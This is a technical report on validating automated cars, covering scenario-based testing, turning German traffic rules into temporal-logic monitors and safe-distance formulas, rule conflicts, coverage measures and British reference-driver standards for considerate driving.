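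Zhao and colleagues conclude that scenario-based testing suits debugging better than final acceptance, for which random driving is the more natural method. They add that random driving sometimes finds the important faults faster, and that scenario tests can support an estimate of risk if engineers know how often each logical scenario occurs and how its parameter values are distributed. Risk is even harder to estimate for social behaviour, because the car's driving style affects which situations it meets. For example, a car that drives timidly gets overtaken more often.

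In *Validating Behavioral Requirements, Conditions, and Rules of Autonomous Systems with Scenario-Based Testing*, Schallau and Naujokat developed tools that sort simulated drives into scenario classes and measure how many classes the drives cover. They still call it an open question whether scenario-based testing can assess a whole operational design domain.

### Five requirements compared

The table applies the questions to five requirements. The answers are judgements, and a narrower ODD could improve some of them.

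| Requirement | Agreed criterion? | Can others follow a script? | Is one encounter enough? | Same across places and time? | Can coverage be shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum acceleration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely |
| Speed limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | The rule, but not the number | Largely |
| Safe following distance | Partly | Largely | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Giving way at a crossing | Partly | Only once the pedestrian is committed to crossing | Partly | Partly | No |
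| Not obstructing traffic unreasonably | No | No | No | No | No |

A speed limit is almost as easy to test as a limit on acceleration. The difficulty is that the car has to know which limit applies, so the catalogue needs scenarios with hidden signs, contradictory signs and temporary limits at roadworks.

A scenario test can only partly settle whether a car keeps a safe following distance. At 100 km/h, the two-second rule taught in Britain gives 56 metres, and the German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 50. A car that keeps 53 metres therefore passes under the German rule but fails under the British one. The test can script the car ahead, since its driver usually pays little attention to the car behind. When another vehicle cuts in, the distance is bound to be too short for a moment, so the pass criterion has to allow the car some time to restore it.

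Giving way at a crossing involves two requirements. Stopping for a pedestrian who is already on the crossing is about as testable as following distance, but showing a hesitant pedestrian at the kerb that it is safe to go is closer to the bottom row. Many traffic rules combine a measurable core with a part that depends on judgement. It often makes sense to split these rules, test the core with scenarios and look for another method for the rest.

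Even for requirements like the one in the bottom row, failing a scenario test can be conclusive, though passing one is not. Whether 20 km/h is unreasonably slow depends on the reason, such as fog or a horse on the road. But a car that stands at an empty junction for two minutes in clear weather has failed on any interpretation of the requirement.

### SWOV on social driving

The Dutch road safety institute SWOV examined how regulations and tests deal with the items in the lower part of this table in its report *Social driving behaviour in automated driving*. According to eDriving's *New study highlights a gap in current automated driving system regulations* (2025), SWOV found that virtual simulation, real-world trials and in-service monitoring are all poorly suited to detecting flaws in social driving. Important interactions with people can go unnoticed because the test conditions are narrow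 or the system relies on reports after the event.

The five questions help explain why different methods share this weakness. Simulation lets engineers repeat an encounter as often as they like, but the people in it are artificial. Road trials involve real people, though someone still has to decide what counts as inconsiderate and wait for enough encounters to see a pattern. In-service monitoring covers far more driving, but pedestrians who step back from the kerb to let the car pass do not usually report it.

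SWOV says that regulators neither require nor test socially aware driving in automated systems. This seems to conflict with TNO's finding that European rules call for "responsible, predictable" behaviour. Both can be true if a duty this general, with no test for it, hardly counts as a requirement in practice.

SWOV recommends clearer definitions, early identification of problems in social interaction, and better tools, such as advanced driving simulators with more realistic models of human behaviour. It wants regulators to act early, because improvements might otherwise come only after something has gone wrong. The summary gives no detection rates for the three methods, so it supports the general direction of these recommendations but can't be used to rank the methods.

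### Assumptions behind every scenario test

The requirements at the top of the table have problems of their own. Neurohr and colleagues went through the whole process of scenario-based testing and listed 16 points that need evidence before the results can support approval. In condensed form, they are:

| Step | What needs evidence |
|---|---|
| The process as a whole | Unambiguous scenario descriptions; small changes in the result for small changes in the parameters, where the tests rely on this; ability to adapt to changes in the real world |
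| Deriving scenarios | Systematic expert work with automated support; identification of all relevant phenomena; representative data; a complete set of scenario classes, or good reasons for leaving some out |
| Setting requirements | Correct, consistent, complete and valid requirements; key elements that are observable and measurable in the test environment |
| Choosing test cases | No loss of valuable cases between the chosen parameter values; valid measures of danger; suitable thresholds; a systematic search of the dangerous region |
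| Running the tests | Valid simulation, including all its models and their interactions |
| Evaluating the results | A combined statement that supports the safety case; sound statistics behind claims about coverage |

They add that the list is probably not exhaustive. The work an entry involves depends on the requirement. To validate a simulation for an acceleration test, engineers mainly need accurate models of the vehicle and the road. For a test of courtesy at a crossing, they also need an accurate model of a hesitant pedestrian.

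The shortcuts in the cut-in test also rely on the assumption about small changes. Neurohr and colleagues doubted that this assumption holds for software that recognises objects by machine learning, because slight changes to an image can make such software misclassify it.

### Are the tests effective and valid?

Li and colleagues judge test methods on effectiveness (finding faults quickly, cheaply and comprehensively) and validity (avoiding false passes and false fails). Most of the methods they reviewed fall short on at least one.

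Li and colleagues give the example of a false pass by a car that joins a main road at constant speed without looking. Another car approaches on the main road at the same speed. If the two collide only when both are within 5 metres of the merge point, the careless car is safe whenever their starting distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres. If a program picks both distances at random between 0 and 100 metres, the careless car passes about 81% of the runs. To avoid false passes, Li and colleagues would use only cases in which the car fails unless it changes its speed.

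False fails come from impossible tasks. If a car on the main road is hit by a driver who ignores a stop sign, its autopilot may have done nothing wrong. The aim is therefore to find the hardest case that the car can still manage, which they do by calculation. Suppose the tested car wants to enter a junction before an approaching car that has priority, and a stationary car is waiting beyond the junction. The tested car can safely go first if two conditions hold:

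t ≤ x_a / v_max and b ≤ x_f

Here t is the time the tested car needs to reach the junction while accelerating, x_a is the approaching car's distance from the junction, and v_max is the speed limit on the approaching car's road. The tested car needs distance b to brake to a stop from its speed at the junction, and x_f is the distance from the junction to the stationary car. In the hardest manageable case, the two sides of each condition are equal. Increasing x_a or x_f makes the task easier.

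Li and colleagues used this to test eight openly available autopilots in simulation, at merges, lane changes and two kinds of intersection. Four were modular systems, with separate components for tasks such as perception and planning, and four were end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model turns sensor input into driving controls. All eight sometimes set off when they did not have enough time. The researchers also checked for two properties that testers usually take for granted.

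An autopilot is "rational" if success in a hard case implies success in easier ones. Five of the eight autopilots tested were not rational, including all four end-to-end systems. In some scenario types, these four crashed or broke a rule in up to 7.3% of the tests after passing harder versions.

An autopilot is "determinate" if it continues a manoeuvre in the same way when the test starts partway through. None of the eight autopilots was determinate when accelerating, and only one was when braking. In one test, the autopilot supplied with Carla started 11 metres from a junction at 5 m/s, accelerated and crossed safely ahead of the approaching car. A second test started 2.7 metres further on, with the speeds and positions taken from that point in the successful run. This time the autopilot accelerated less and the two cars collided.

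The shortcuts that make scenario testing practical, including the halving procedure for finding the smallest safe gap, are unreliable for such software. The eight autopilots are open systems tested in simulation, so their results do not show how often a commercial car behaves this way, but they do give an approval authority good reason to ask for evidence. A manufacturer could provide it by running a sample of easier cases and restarting some successful runs from the middle. Li and colleagues go further and argue that developers must design autopilots to be rational and determinate, because they see no other realistic way to guarantee the necessary reliability. However, they find it hard to imagine how anyone could do this for end-to-end systems.

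### What scenarios are still good for

Scenario tests work well for reproducing a known failure. Suppose an automated car brakes too late for a child who runs out from behind an ice-cream van. Engineers can rebuild the situation, confirm the fault, change the software and run the same case again. They need to agree only that the car should have braked earlier in this case, which does not require a complete catalogue of scenarios or a general theory of good driving.

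They can then keep the scenario and run it after every update, which software engineers call a regression test. An update meant to make the car less hesitant at junctions might also make it brake later for children, and a stored scenario can catch this before release. Given the Carla result, storing a group of variants is safer than storing one exact reconstruction.

Scenarios also document what the engineers assumed. *AutonomyLens* (2026), which describes a testing process for autonomous systems, treats each scenario as a structured, versioned record of the system's goal, the surroundings, the other actors and difficulties such as gusts of wind or a poor satellite signal. Language models can help draft these records, but the drafts still go through validation and review. Bartocci and colleagues also see an advantage in scenarios being both rigorous and readable by people. If the pedestrian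 in a record steps out after three seconds whatever the car does, a reviewer can see at once that the test does not cover hesitation.

Better criteria would make more requirements testable. The German rule on overtaking cyclists did this for one requirement by replacing "sufficient" with a number. TNO attempts something similar in its StreetProof programme, a service separate from its scenario-based safety assessment. Its researchers express formal and informal rules of driving as formulas, build behavioural models from recorded traffic and turn these into technical specifications. People then make the final judgement on whether the resulting behaviour is acceptable.

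More responsive simulated road users would also help. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents EVITA, a tool that generates scenarios in which several automated vehicles interact. Its evaluation covers traffic-rule violations as well as collisions, and also checks whether a few vehicles are enough to produce complex interactions, because small scenarios are easier to debug. Each vehicle reacts to the others, unlike vehicles that follow a fixed script, but none has a human driver. To test courtesy at a crossing this way, engineers would need a simulated pedestrian who hesitates when a real one would.

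## How to turn a traffic rule into an automatic check

A rule monitor is a program that checks a recorded or live drive against a formally written rule. Writing one for a speed limit is easy if the map contains the limits. Most traffic law is harder because legislators wrote it for people, who can judge what "as soon as possible" means on a busy motorway. Someone has to define such phrases before a program can check them.

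The work has six steps:

1. Read the provision, together with related provisions and traffic signs.
2. Record the legal interpretation in plain language, with the court decisions and commentaries behind it.
3. Define each term as a condition on measurable quantities, such as position and speed.
4. Combine the conditions into a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events.
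5. Run the formula as a monitor on recorded drives.
6. Have lawyers review disputed cases, and correct whichever earlier step went wrong.

The first four steps follow *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, which formalizes a set of rules for German motorways. The paper keeps the plain-language version in step 2 so that lawyers can check it without reading formulas.

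### Overtaking as an example

Section 5 of the StVO, the German traffic code, covers overtaking. A driver who moves into the left lane to overtake must not endanger anyone following in that lane, must return to the right as soon as possible, and must not obstruct the person being overtaken. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues turned these duties into a monitor with the help of lawyers from Würzburg.

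The legal analysis narrowed the terms. According to German courts and commentaries, a driver may pull out even if the person behind has to slow down, as long as that person can do so safely. On returning to the right lane, the driver must not force anyone to brake and must leave a safe distance. The law gives no figure for this distance, but it must be long enough for the vehicle behind to stop if the one in front makes an emergency stop.

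Rizaldi and colleagues had to define even "overtaking", which they split at four moments: the car first touches the lane divider, is completely in the left lane, touches the divider again on the way back, and is completely back in its original lane. A program finds these moments by comparing the car's outline with the lane boundaries. They defined both "endanger" and "obstruct" as failing to keep a safe distance from the vehicle behind. They took "as soon as possible" to mean that the car must start moving back to its original lane exactly when the distance is large enough.

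Rizaldi and colleagues tried the monitor on a simulated car that starts at 60 km/h and overtakes another travelling at 40 km/h. The car satisfied every rule except the one about returning, because it did not start moving back as soon as it could, which few people would call an offence. When they required only that the car not return too early, the same run passed, but this version would also pass a car that stayed in the left lane for the rest of the journey. A rule that allowed a few seconds' delay would avoid both problems. They point to a temporal logic that can express such a delay, though someone would still have to choose the number of seconds.

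### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

Ordinary logic deals with statements that are true or false at one moment, such as "the car is behind the markings". Temporal logic adds operators that connect moments:

- **Always p**: p is true at every moment from now until the end of the recording.
- **Eventually p**: p is true at one or more of those moments.
- **p until q**: q becomes true at some moment, and p is true at every moment before that.

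At a pedestrian crossing, an engineer might write "always (speed ≤ speed limit)" or "eventually (the pedestrian reaches the far kerb)". The duty to wait could become:

always (pedestrian on the crossing → (car behind the markings until crossing clear))

The arrow means "if … then". If the recording ends while the pedestrian is still crossing, q never becomes true, and the car fails the check even though it has done nothing wrong. Engineers therefore also have to decide how to treat recordings that end too soon.

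"Eventually" and "always" can both be defined using "until". "Eventually p" is the same as "true until p", and "always p" means that "not p" never happens. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, build their logic this way and add an operator for "at least a given share of the time". For example, they count a car as driving through a junction if its road belongs to a junction in at least 80% of the recorded moments. This is useful for sorting recordings that don't start and end exactly at the junction, but it doesn't suit a rule about red lights, which must hold at every moment.

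Maierhofer and colleagues use metric temporal logic, in which an operator can have a time limit, such as "eventually within 3 seconds". They also use operators that refer to the past, including "once", which means something was true at an earlier moment.

### The safe-distance rule

The legal idea behind a safe distance is that the following car can stop without hitting the car in front, even if that car brakes as hard as it can. The following car drives at speed v and the car in front at speed u. When the car in front brakes at rate b, the following car brakes at a constant rate a after a reaction time δ.

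During the reaction time, the follower covers vδ. It then needs another v²/(2a) to stop. The leader needs u²/(2b), and the follower can use that stretch of road too. The gap at the start must therefore exceed:

d_safe = vδ + v²/(2a) − u²/(2b)

If the follower drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the leader at 25 m/s, with a reaction time of 1 second and braking of 8 m/s² for both, the distance is:

30 + 900/16 − 625/16 = 30 + 56.25 − 39.06 ≈ 47 m

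A monitor with these values fails the car at a gap of 45 metres and passes it at 50.

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop. If the follower can brake harder than the leader, the cars may touch while both are still moving, even though the follower would have stopped further back. Rizaldi and colleagues derived a separate formula for this case. They then used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that their complete checker accepts a gap exactly when no collision can follow. The proof covers the mathematics but not the choice of δ, a and b, which has a large effect:

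| Assumptions | Follower at 30 m/s, leader at 25 m/s | Both at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time 1 s, both brake at 8 m/s² | 47 m | 30 m |
| Reaction time 1 s, follower brakes at 6 m/s², leader at 8 m/s² | 66 m | 49 m |
| Reaction time 0.3 s, follower brakes at 10 m/s², leader at 10.5 m/s² | 24 m | 11 m |
| German rule of thumb (half the speedometer reading) | 54 m | 54 m |

The first row uses the values from Rizaldi and colleagues' example, and the third uses values from Maierhofer and colleagues. The second row illustrates a follower with weaker brakes or a heavy load. A short reaction time is plausible for a computer, but braking at 10 m/s² needs a dry road and good tyres. According to the legal commentary that Rizaldi and colleagues cite, the distance depends on the road surface, so a monitor that keeps the same values in the rain checks a different rule from the one in the commentary.

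### The exception for a car that has just cut in

When another car cuts in, the gap can suddenly be too short through no fault of the driver behind. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore suspend the rule for three seconds from the start of a cut-in. In simplified form:

always (other car ahead in the same lane, and not once within the last 3 s (other car began to cut in) → gap > d_safe)

The exception needs its own definition of a cut-in. In their version, another car is cutting in when it occupies more than one lane, overlaps the tested car's lane and is angled towards it. Only the other car's movement counts, so the tested car gets no grace period if it causes the short gap by changing lanes itself. But a driver ahead who keeps drifting across the lane line could restart the three-second grace period each time, suspending the rule for as long as the drifting continues.

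The three seconds also determine how hard the car has to brake. Suppose the tested car is travelling at 30 m/s when another car cuts in 20 metres ahead at 25 m/s. Under the first set of assumptions, the required gap is 47 metres. Braking at 2.5 m/s² for the full three seconds is just enough, because the tested car slows to 22.5 m/s, which reduces the required gap to about 15 metres, and the actual gap is then about 16. Braking at 2 m/s² is not enough. Another of Maierhofer and colleagues' rules forbids unnecessary braking harder than 2 m/s², so it has its own exception for cars that are too close to the vehicle ahead.

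More exceptions may be necessary. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s with a gap of 35 metres, 5 more than the rule requires. The leader slows gently, at 2 m/s². One second later, before the follower has reacted, the gap is 34 metres and the required distance has risen to 37. The follower now violates the rule, although most people would see nothing wrong with its driving. An engineer could add a second grace period for when the leader slows down, but would have to decide how long it lasts and whether it applies to a follower that was already too close.

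### Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis

Salem and colleagues object to translating law directly into formulas because the formulas don't record the assumptions behind them. Someone who reads "gap > d_safe" cannot see why the reaction time is one second, or in which situations anyone checked that value. Their alternative, Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis, includes the reasoning in the specification.

The first step is to choose sources, such as a section of the StVO, the administrative guideline for it and relevant court decisions. Experts then write an assessment in the form German lawyers use for a case. They pose a question, list the legal conditions, apply them to the scenario and state the result.

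Engineers transfer this assessment to two ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of things and relations that a program can reason about. One describes the road, including lanes, signs, markings and road users. The other contains facts, possible manoeuvres and the legal sources for them. The rules for the pedestrian crossing described earlier form a chain, and each step has a recorded source. The administrative guideline is the source for inferring a valid crossing from the markings and sign, and section 26 of the StVO is the source for the duty to stop. The engineers themselves assumed that a pedestrian's position indicates an intention to cross, and the specification labels this as an assumption.

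That assumption failed in the second example scenario, where the pedestrian crossed just before the markings. The written record helped the researchers see which link to change, so they could leave the others alone. Salem and colleagues contrast this with Maierhofer and colleagues' rules, which list their legal sources but not the assumptions made for particular scenarios. The researchers still had to think of the second scenario and notice that its outcome was wrong themselves.

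They also drew the chain as a graph, with facts as nodes and arrows between them. They found this the most useful form for discussions with lawyers, who can point to any arrow they disagree with.

The program's consistency check cannot detect wrongly chosen sources, an incomplete description of the road, or mistakes people make when they enter a scenario by hand. Salem and colleagues do not claim that the method guarantees legal compliance.

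Salem and colleagues have so far applied the ontology only to functional scenarios, which are described in words, so "near the crossing" refers to a zone on a simple grid and has no value in metres. The ontology therefore supports the second of the six steps better than the third. For more detailed scenarios, they suggest combining it with temporal logic. The ontology could then document why a threshold exists, and the monitor could apply that threshold.

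### When rules conflict

If a lorry breaks down in a narrow street with a solid line along the middle, a monitor with the rule "always (car does not cross a solid line)" fails every car that crosses the line to get past the lorry. A car that obeys the rule waits until someone tows the lorry away, and may break a rule against obstructing traffic by waiting.

One solution is to add another exception, which would have to define when a vehicle counts as broken down rather than waiting at a traffic light. Another is to rank the rules, as in the "rulebooks" that Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019. A rulebook measures how badly a planned manoeuvre would violate each rule and orders the rules by importance. The best plan is the one with the least serious violations under that order.

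For the lorry, the car might compare three plans:

| Plan | Collision risk | Solid line crossed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the lorry | None | No | Possibly hours |
| Drive around it once the other lane is clear | Very low | Yes | Seconds |
| Drive around it at once, towards an oncoming car | High | Yes | None |

If collision risk comes first, the third plan loses under any order of the other two rules. Suppose the second plan's very low risk counts as zero. If the solid line ranks above delay, the car waits for hours. If delay ranks above the solid line, the car drives around the lorry, but the same order would also let it cross a solid line to overtake a slow tractor and save ten seconds. A strict ranking cannot distinguish the lorry from the tractor without an addition such as a delay rule that applies only when the road is completely blocked.

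Salem and colleagues similarly criticize Censi and colleagues for not explaining how to choose a rulebook for a given situation. Later work introduced rulebooks that depend on the situation, but somebody still has to justify each ranking. Rulebooks are most useful for making a choice between rules visible, so that someone who thinks the car should have waited can look up the ranking and argue about it.

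Approval tests face a similar problem when they evaluate what a car has already done. The British project MUSICC built a prototype database of scenarios for approving automated vehicles. Its pass/fail scheme, which Myers and Saigol (2020) describe in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, combines two types of test. In a prescriptive test, the system fails if it commits a single violation. In a risk-based test, each run receives a severity score, and the system fails if serious scores are too frequent.

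Traffic rules can fall under either type of test. The car must obey them as long as everyone else behaves reasonably; otherwise, a violation only adds to the severity score. A car that swerves over a solid line to avoid a driver who pulled out without looking would therefore not fail automatically. Short safety margins and inconsiderate behaviour always come under the risk-based tests, because a good driver may occasionally follow a little too closely to avoid braking hard.

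To set the limit for a type of scenario, the regulator divides the tolerated rate of an outcome by how often the scenario occurs:

acceptable share of runs = tolerated events per hour / scenarios per hour

If the regulator tolerates one short gap after a cut-in per 10 hours of driving (0.1 per hour), and cut-ins happen twice an hour, then short gaps are tolerated in 0.1/2, or 5%, of cut-in tests. Each limit covers events of a given severity or worse. Otherwise, a collision with the car in front would not count toward the limit on short gaps.

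This works better for minor, frequent events than for severe ones. If the limit is one severe outcome in 10 million runs, a system that only just meets it still has a 37% chance of completing 10 million runs without one. Neither zero nor two severe outcomes in 10 million runs would prove whether a system meets the limit.

The scheme also depends on the term "unreasonable" behaviour, which someone still has to define. If the lorry broke down through nobody's fault, everyone has behaved reasonably, so a car that crosses the line fails. MUSICC stores its scoring rules as a short program with each logical scenario, so engineers could write an exception for this one. But Myers and Saigol do not say what the detailed rules should be, for example when it is safe to overtake a cyclist, and they leave the tolerated rates to regulators. When they published the scheme, they knew of no one who had tested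 a real automated vehicle with the database.

### Checking every recorded kilometre

Unlike scenario-specific criteria, a formula that begins with "always" can apply to any drive, so engineers can run the same monitor on a track test, a simulation or a year of test driving. They can also use it to search for violations in generated traffic. Rizaldi and colleagues had in mind a black box that records the movements of the car and the vehicles around it. Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules on the recorded paths of more than 2,500 vehicles and found that only about 37% of the vehicles obeyed all the rules tested.

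Continuous checking helps when a single encounter cannot show whether a car meets a requirement. For example, if a car follows too closely only when it is about to change lanes, a monitor can count every such case over thousands of kilometres, including those driven while engineers were testing something else.

A rule of the form "if … then" passes whenever its condition does not arise, so the counts need careful interpretation. Every vehicle in Maierhofer and colleagues' recordings satisfied the rule about leaving an emergency lane in a traffic jam, but the rule never applied in them. The perfect score shows that the monitor raised no false alarms, but it does not show whether drivers make room for ambulances. A useful report therefore gives the number of times the condition arose as well as the number of violations.

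A monitor that relies on the tested car's own log can miss the car's worst mistakes. If the car fails to detect a cyclist, the log contains no cyclist, and the monitor finds no violation. Maierhofer and colleagues took most of their recordings from a dataset filmed by drones over German motorways, which does not depend on any car's sensors.

Some rules are also easier to check afterwards than to follow at the time. One of Maierhofer and colleagues' rules forbids a car from moving into the right-hand lane if a vehicle on the slip road ahead is about to join the motorway. Their formula uses the later part of the recording to check whether the vehicle eventually joins. The tested car could only have guessed this from the vehicle's speed and position, so a lawyer might reasonably excuse some of the violations the formula finds.

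On public roads, the monitor also needs information about which rules apply at each point. Glatzki (2023), in *Methodology for Specifying and Testing Traffic Rule Compliance for Automated Driving*, derives constraints such as speed limits, lane boundaries and rights of way from the road layout, then derives test criteria from those constraints.

### Counting what the drives have covered

A million kilometres on empty motorways would provide little evidence about driving at junctions. Schallau and colleagues developed tree-based scenario classification to count the kinds of situation a set of drives contains. The tree's branches divide driving into features, such as road type, weather, oncoming traffic and a pedestrian crossing. A temporal-logic formula determines whether each feature is present in a recorded segment, and the combination of features present is the segment's scenario class.

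Three independent yes/no features give 2³ = 8 possible classes. A set of drives that contains only one of these classes has a coverage of 12.5%. The tree reduces the number of classes by ruling out some impossible combinations, such as a lane change on a single-lane road.

The researchers tried this on 100 five-minute simulated drives, each with up to 200 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. They treated each vehicle in turn as the tested car and cut the recordings into 113,767 segments, each covering a junction or a stretch of road. This gave 1,104 hours of driving data, but much of it shows the same eight hours of traffic from different vehicles.

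| Features counted | Share of possible classes seen |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Pedestrians crossing in different conditions | Over 90% |
| Other moving road users | 72% |
| Roads and moving road users combined | 48% |
| All features combined | 26% |

The simulation had produced every class of road and sign after about 12,000 segments. With all features combined, 3,702 classes were still missing at the end. Of the 175 observed classes that combined roads with moving road users, 15 accounted for three quarters of the segments. More driving of the same kind would mostly have added to those 15. The list of missing pairs is more useful to a test engineer because it shows what to simulate next. For example, a stop sign never appeared with heavy traffic, so the next simulation could include that pair.

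A low percentage does not necessarily mean that the tests were poor, because some of the missing classes may be impossible in practice. A high percentage can also mislead, because one segment is enough to cover a class, whatever the speeds and distances in it, and the tree contains only the features someone chose to include. In this tree, a pedestrian counts as crossing only when standing in the car's lane, at most 10 metres ahead. Someone hesitating at the kerb does not count, so the drives could reach 100% for pedestrians without the car ever having to show that it was yielding.

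Schallau and Naujokat connect the tree to rule monitors. When a segment belongs to the class in which the car must yield at a junction, a monitor checks whether the car yielded. The result includes the violations and the number of opportunities to commit them.

### When the formula misstates the law

A monitor checks driving only against the formula, so it repeats any mistake in the formula on every kilometre. With Maierhofer and colleagues' values, a car at 108 km/h may follow another at the same speed with a gap of 11 metres, about a fifth of the German rule of thumb. The overtaking rule has a similar weakness. Under Rizaldi and colleagues' assumptions, a car travelling at 60 km/h could pull back in less than 1.5 metres ahead of the car it has overtaken, which is travelling at 40 km/h. The faster car would move away quickly, and even an emergency stop would not cause a collision, but the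 other driver might well feel obstructed.

The law forbids driving so slowly that one impedes traffic without good reason. Schallau and Naujokat call this rule too vague for automatic evaluation, but Maierhofer and colleagues formalised it by adding numbers that are not in the law. They set the threshold at 15 m/s (54 km/h) below the speed that the road, visibility and vehicle allow. Where there is no speed limit, they assume a suggested speed of about 132 km/h, so a car alone on a clear motorway complies at 80 km/h. The formula has an exception for a car stuck behind a slow vehicle, but no general exception for the other good reasons that the law accepts.

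The two research groups disagree about whether such precision is desirable. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic law is imprecise because courts have to decide cases with little evidence. They think exact rules make sense for automated cars, which record what happened. Salem and colleagues reply that legislators often deliberately leave terms open to keep the law flexible and let it develop. They add that German legal scholars do not generally accept that formalising law is permissible. Both arguments have some force, but for different rules. Better records help to settle how large a gap was, but not whether a driver had a good reason to go slowly.

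Lawyers have had a limited part in formalising traffic rules. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff list nine earlier formalisations, only two of which took account of court decisions and feedback from lawyers. Existing formulas also cover only parts of the law. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), which deals with German dual carriageways, found no comprehensive formal set of traffic rules. Researchers have since added rules for intersections, and *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) lists a project that uses a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. Such translation could make formulas faster to write, but a lawyer would still have to check the interpretation behind each one.

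Outside Germany, engineers need a new legal analysis even for familiar manoeuvres. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a formal version of the overtaking rules in Queensland, Australia. The developers of this version simulated overtaking to test whether it could be used to determine when the manoeuvre was safe.

Engineers should select passes as well as violations for the legal review. If lawyers see only the violations, they can correct a formula that is too strict but will not notice one that is too lenient. Cases just above or below a threshold are especially useful, as are drives in which an exception changed the result. The lawyers should judge each recording before they see the monitor's verdict, so that it does not influence them.

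When the review or a change in the law leads to a new formula, engineers can apply it to old recordings if those contain the data it needs. The MUSICC prototype makes this easy by saving the data from each simulated run separately from the scoring rules. Engineers can't recheck a log that stores only "safe distance kept: yes" against a new definition of a safe distance, so the log needs measurements such as the gap and both speeds.

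## How to set a standard for considerate driving where the law gives none

Suppose an automated car is waiting in a side road to turn onto a main road. Any gap it could use would make the next driver on the main road slow down a little. Engineers can write a monitor for this manoeuvre only after someone has decided how much braking is acceptable, and traffic codes give no figure. Four kinds of source could supply one:

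| Source | How it would settle the question |
|---|---|
| A legal reference driver | Ask what a careful and competent driver would do at this junction |
| Measured behaviour | Record how hard drivers who pull out make others brake |
| Stated expectations | Ask people how much braking a driver should have to put up with |
| Ratings of driving | Show people examples of cars pulling out and ask which they prefer |

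The answers can differ, because people often do things on the road that they would call rude if someone asked them.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's law on automated vehicles includes a reference driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads safer overall.

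British law already judges human drivers against the standard of a competent and careful driver, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) points out. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of such a driver. Driving without reasonable consideration for others is also an offence if it inconveniences someone. A court can apply these standards to one driver after the event, but they don't include a threshold that an engineer could use to test a car in advance.

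The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out a draft of the statement, with ten principles. Consultation on the draft ran from 17 June to 9 September 2026, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. The full regulatory framework should follow by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of parliamentary correspondence (2026).

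The two draft principles that most directly concern consideration have no thresholds. One is that vehicles should behave predictably, in a way that other road users understand. The other is that they should interact safely with everyone, which includes "being considerate" around pedestrians, cyclists, children and others at particular risk.

The Department for Transport decided to describe the reference driver by behaviour in its draft rather than set a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show that a vehicle meets such a target, and collision figures would be available only after the vehicle was on the road. Other authorities are taking a similar approach. Two British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, and the Dutch approval authority, RDW, is considering a comparison with drivers good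 enough to enter examiner training.

A reference driver's main advantage is flexibility, since an examiner can allow for fog or a long queue behind the car. However, examiners may disagree, and simulated runs still need a numerical criterion. The driver models in UN Regulation No. 157 provide one only for braking to avoid a collision.

People also disagree about which drivers count as careful and competent. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate groups for drivers and non-drivers. Most of the drivers thought that most British motorists were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so. In Stirling, some non-drivers thought only the top 5% of drivers met the standard, while another thought half did.

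The share of participants who considered the "careful and competent driver" benchmark reasonable rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. During the workshops, the organisers showed them a chart that placed this driver well above the average one, so some of the support depended on an explanation that is not in the phrase itself.

Some drivers in Leicester wanted the standard to require driving to be "considerate" as well as careful and competent, and gave letting people out at junctions as an example. A driver in Stirling wondered whether letting someone out was careful or competent, or merely polite. If "careful and competent" is read narrowly, a car could meet the standard without ever letting anyone out.

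### What drivers do

Basing the standard on recordings of real traffic avoids arguments about how an imaginary driver would behave. Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, measured how closely drivers in the Waymo Open Motion dataset kept to two rules. The dataset contains more than 100,000 twenty-second recordings of urban and suburban traffic in six American cities.

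For following distance, the researchers used the three-second rule, which is advice rather than law in the United States. A driver should stay at least as far back as the car travels in three seconds. They scored each vehicle once per second and averaged the results:

distance score = gap to the vehicle ahead / distance travelled in 3 s

speed score = speed limit / actual speed

Both scores have a maximum of 1, which means full compliance. A car at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in three seconds, so a gap of 21 metres scores 0.5. A car doing 40 mph where the limit is 30 scores 0.75.

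| | Following distance | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.867 | 0.967 |
| Full compliance | Over 50% of drivers | Over 60% of the time |
| Scores of 0.75 or more | Almost 80% | Almost all |

The distance scores depend heavily on the choice of rule. A driver who keeps exactly the two seconds taught in Britain scores 0.67, and one who follows the German rule of thumb scores 0.6. Many of the recorded "violations" would therefore satisfy the advice given to drivers elsewhere. The speed scores leave out vehicles travelling below 80% of the limit, so they are more representative of drivers who were free to choose their speed than of traffic as a whole.

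Bogdoll and colleagues consider slight deviations from the rules socially accepted and argue that automated cars need information about them to drive more flexibly. But the recordings contain only positions and speeds, so they cannot show whether the driver in front felt pressured.

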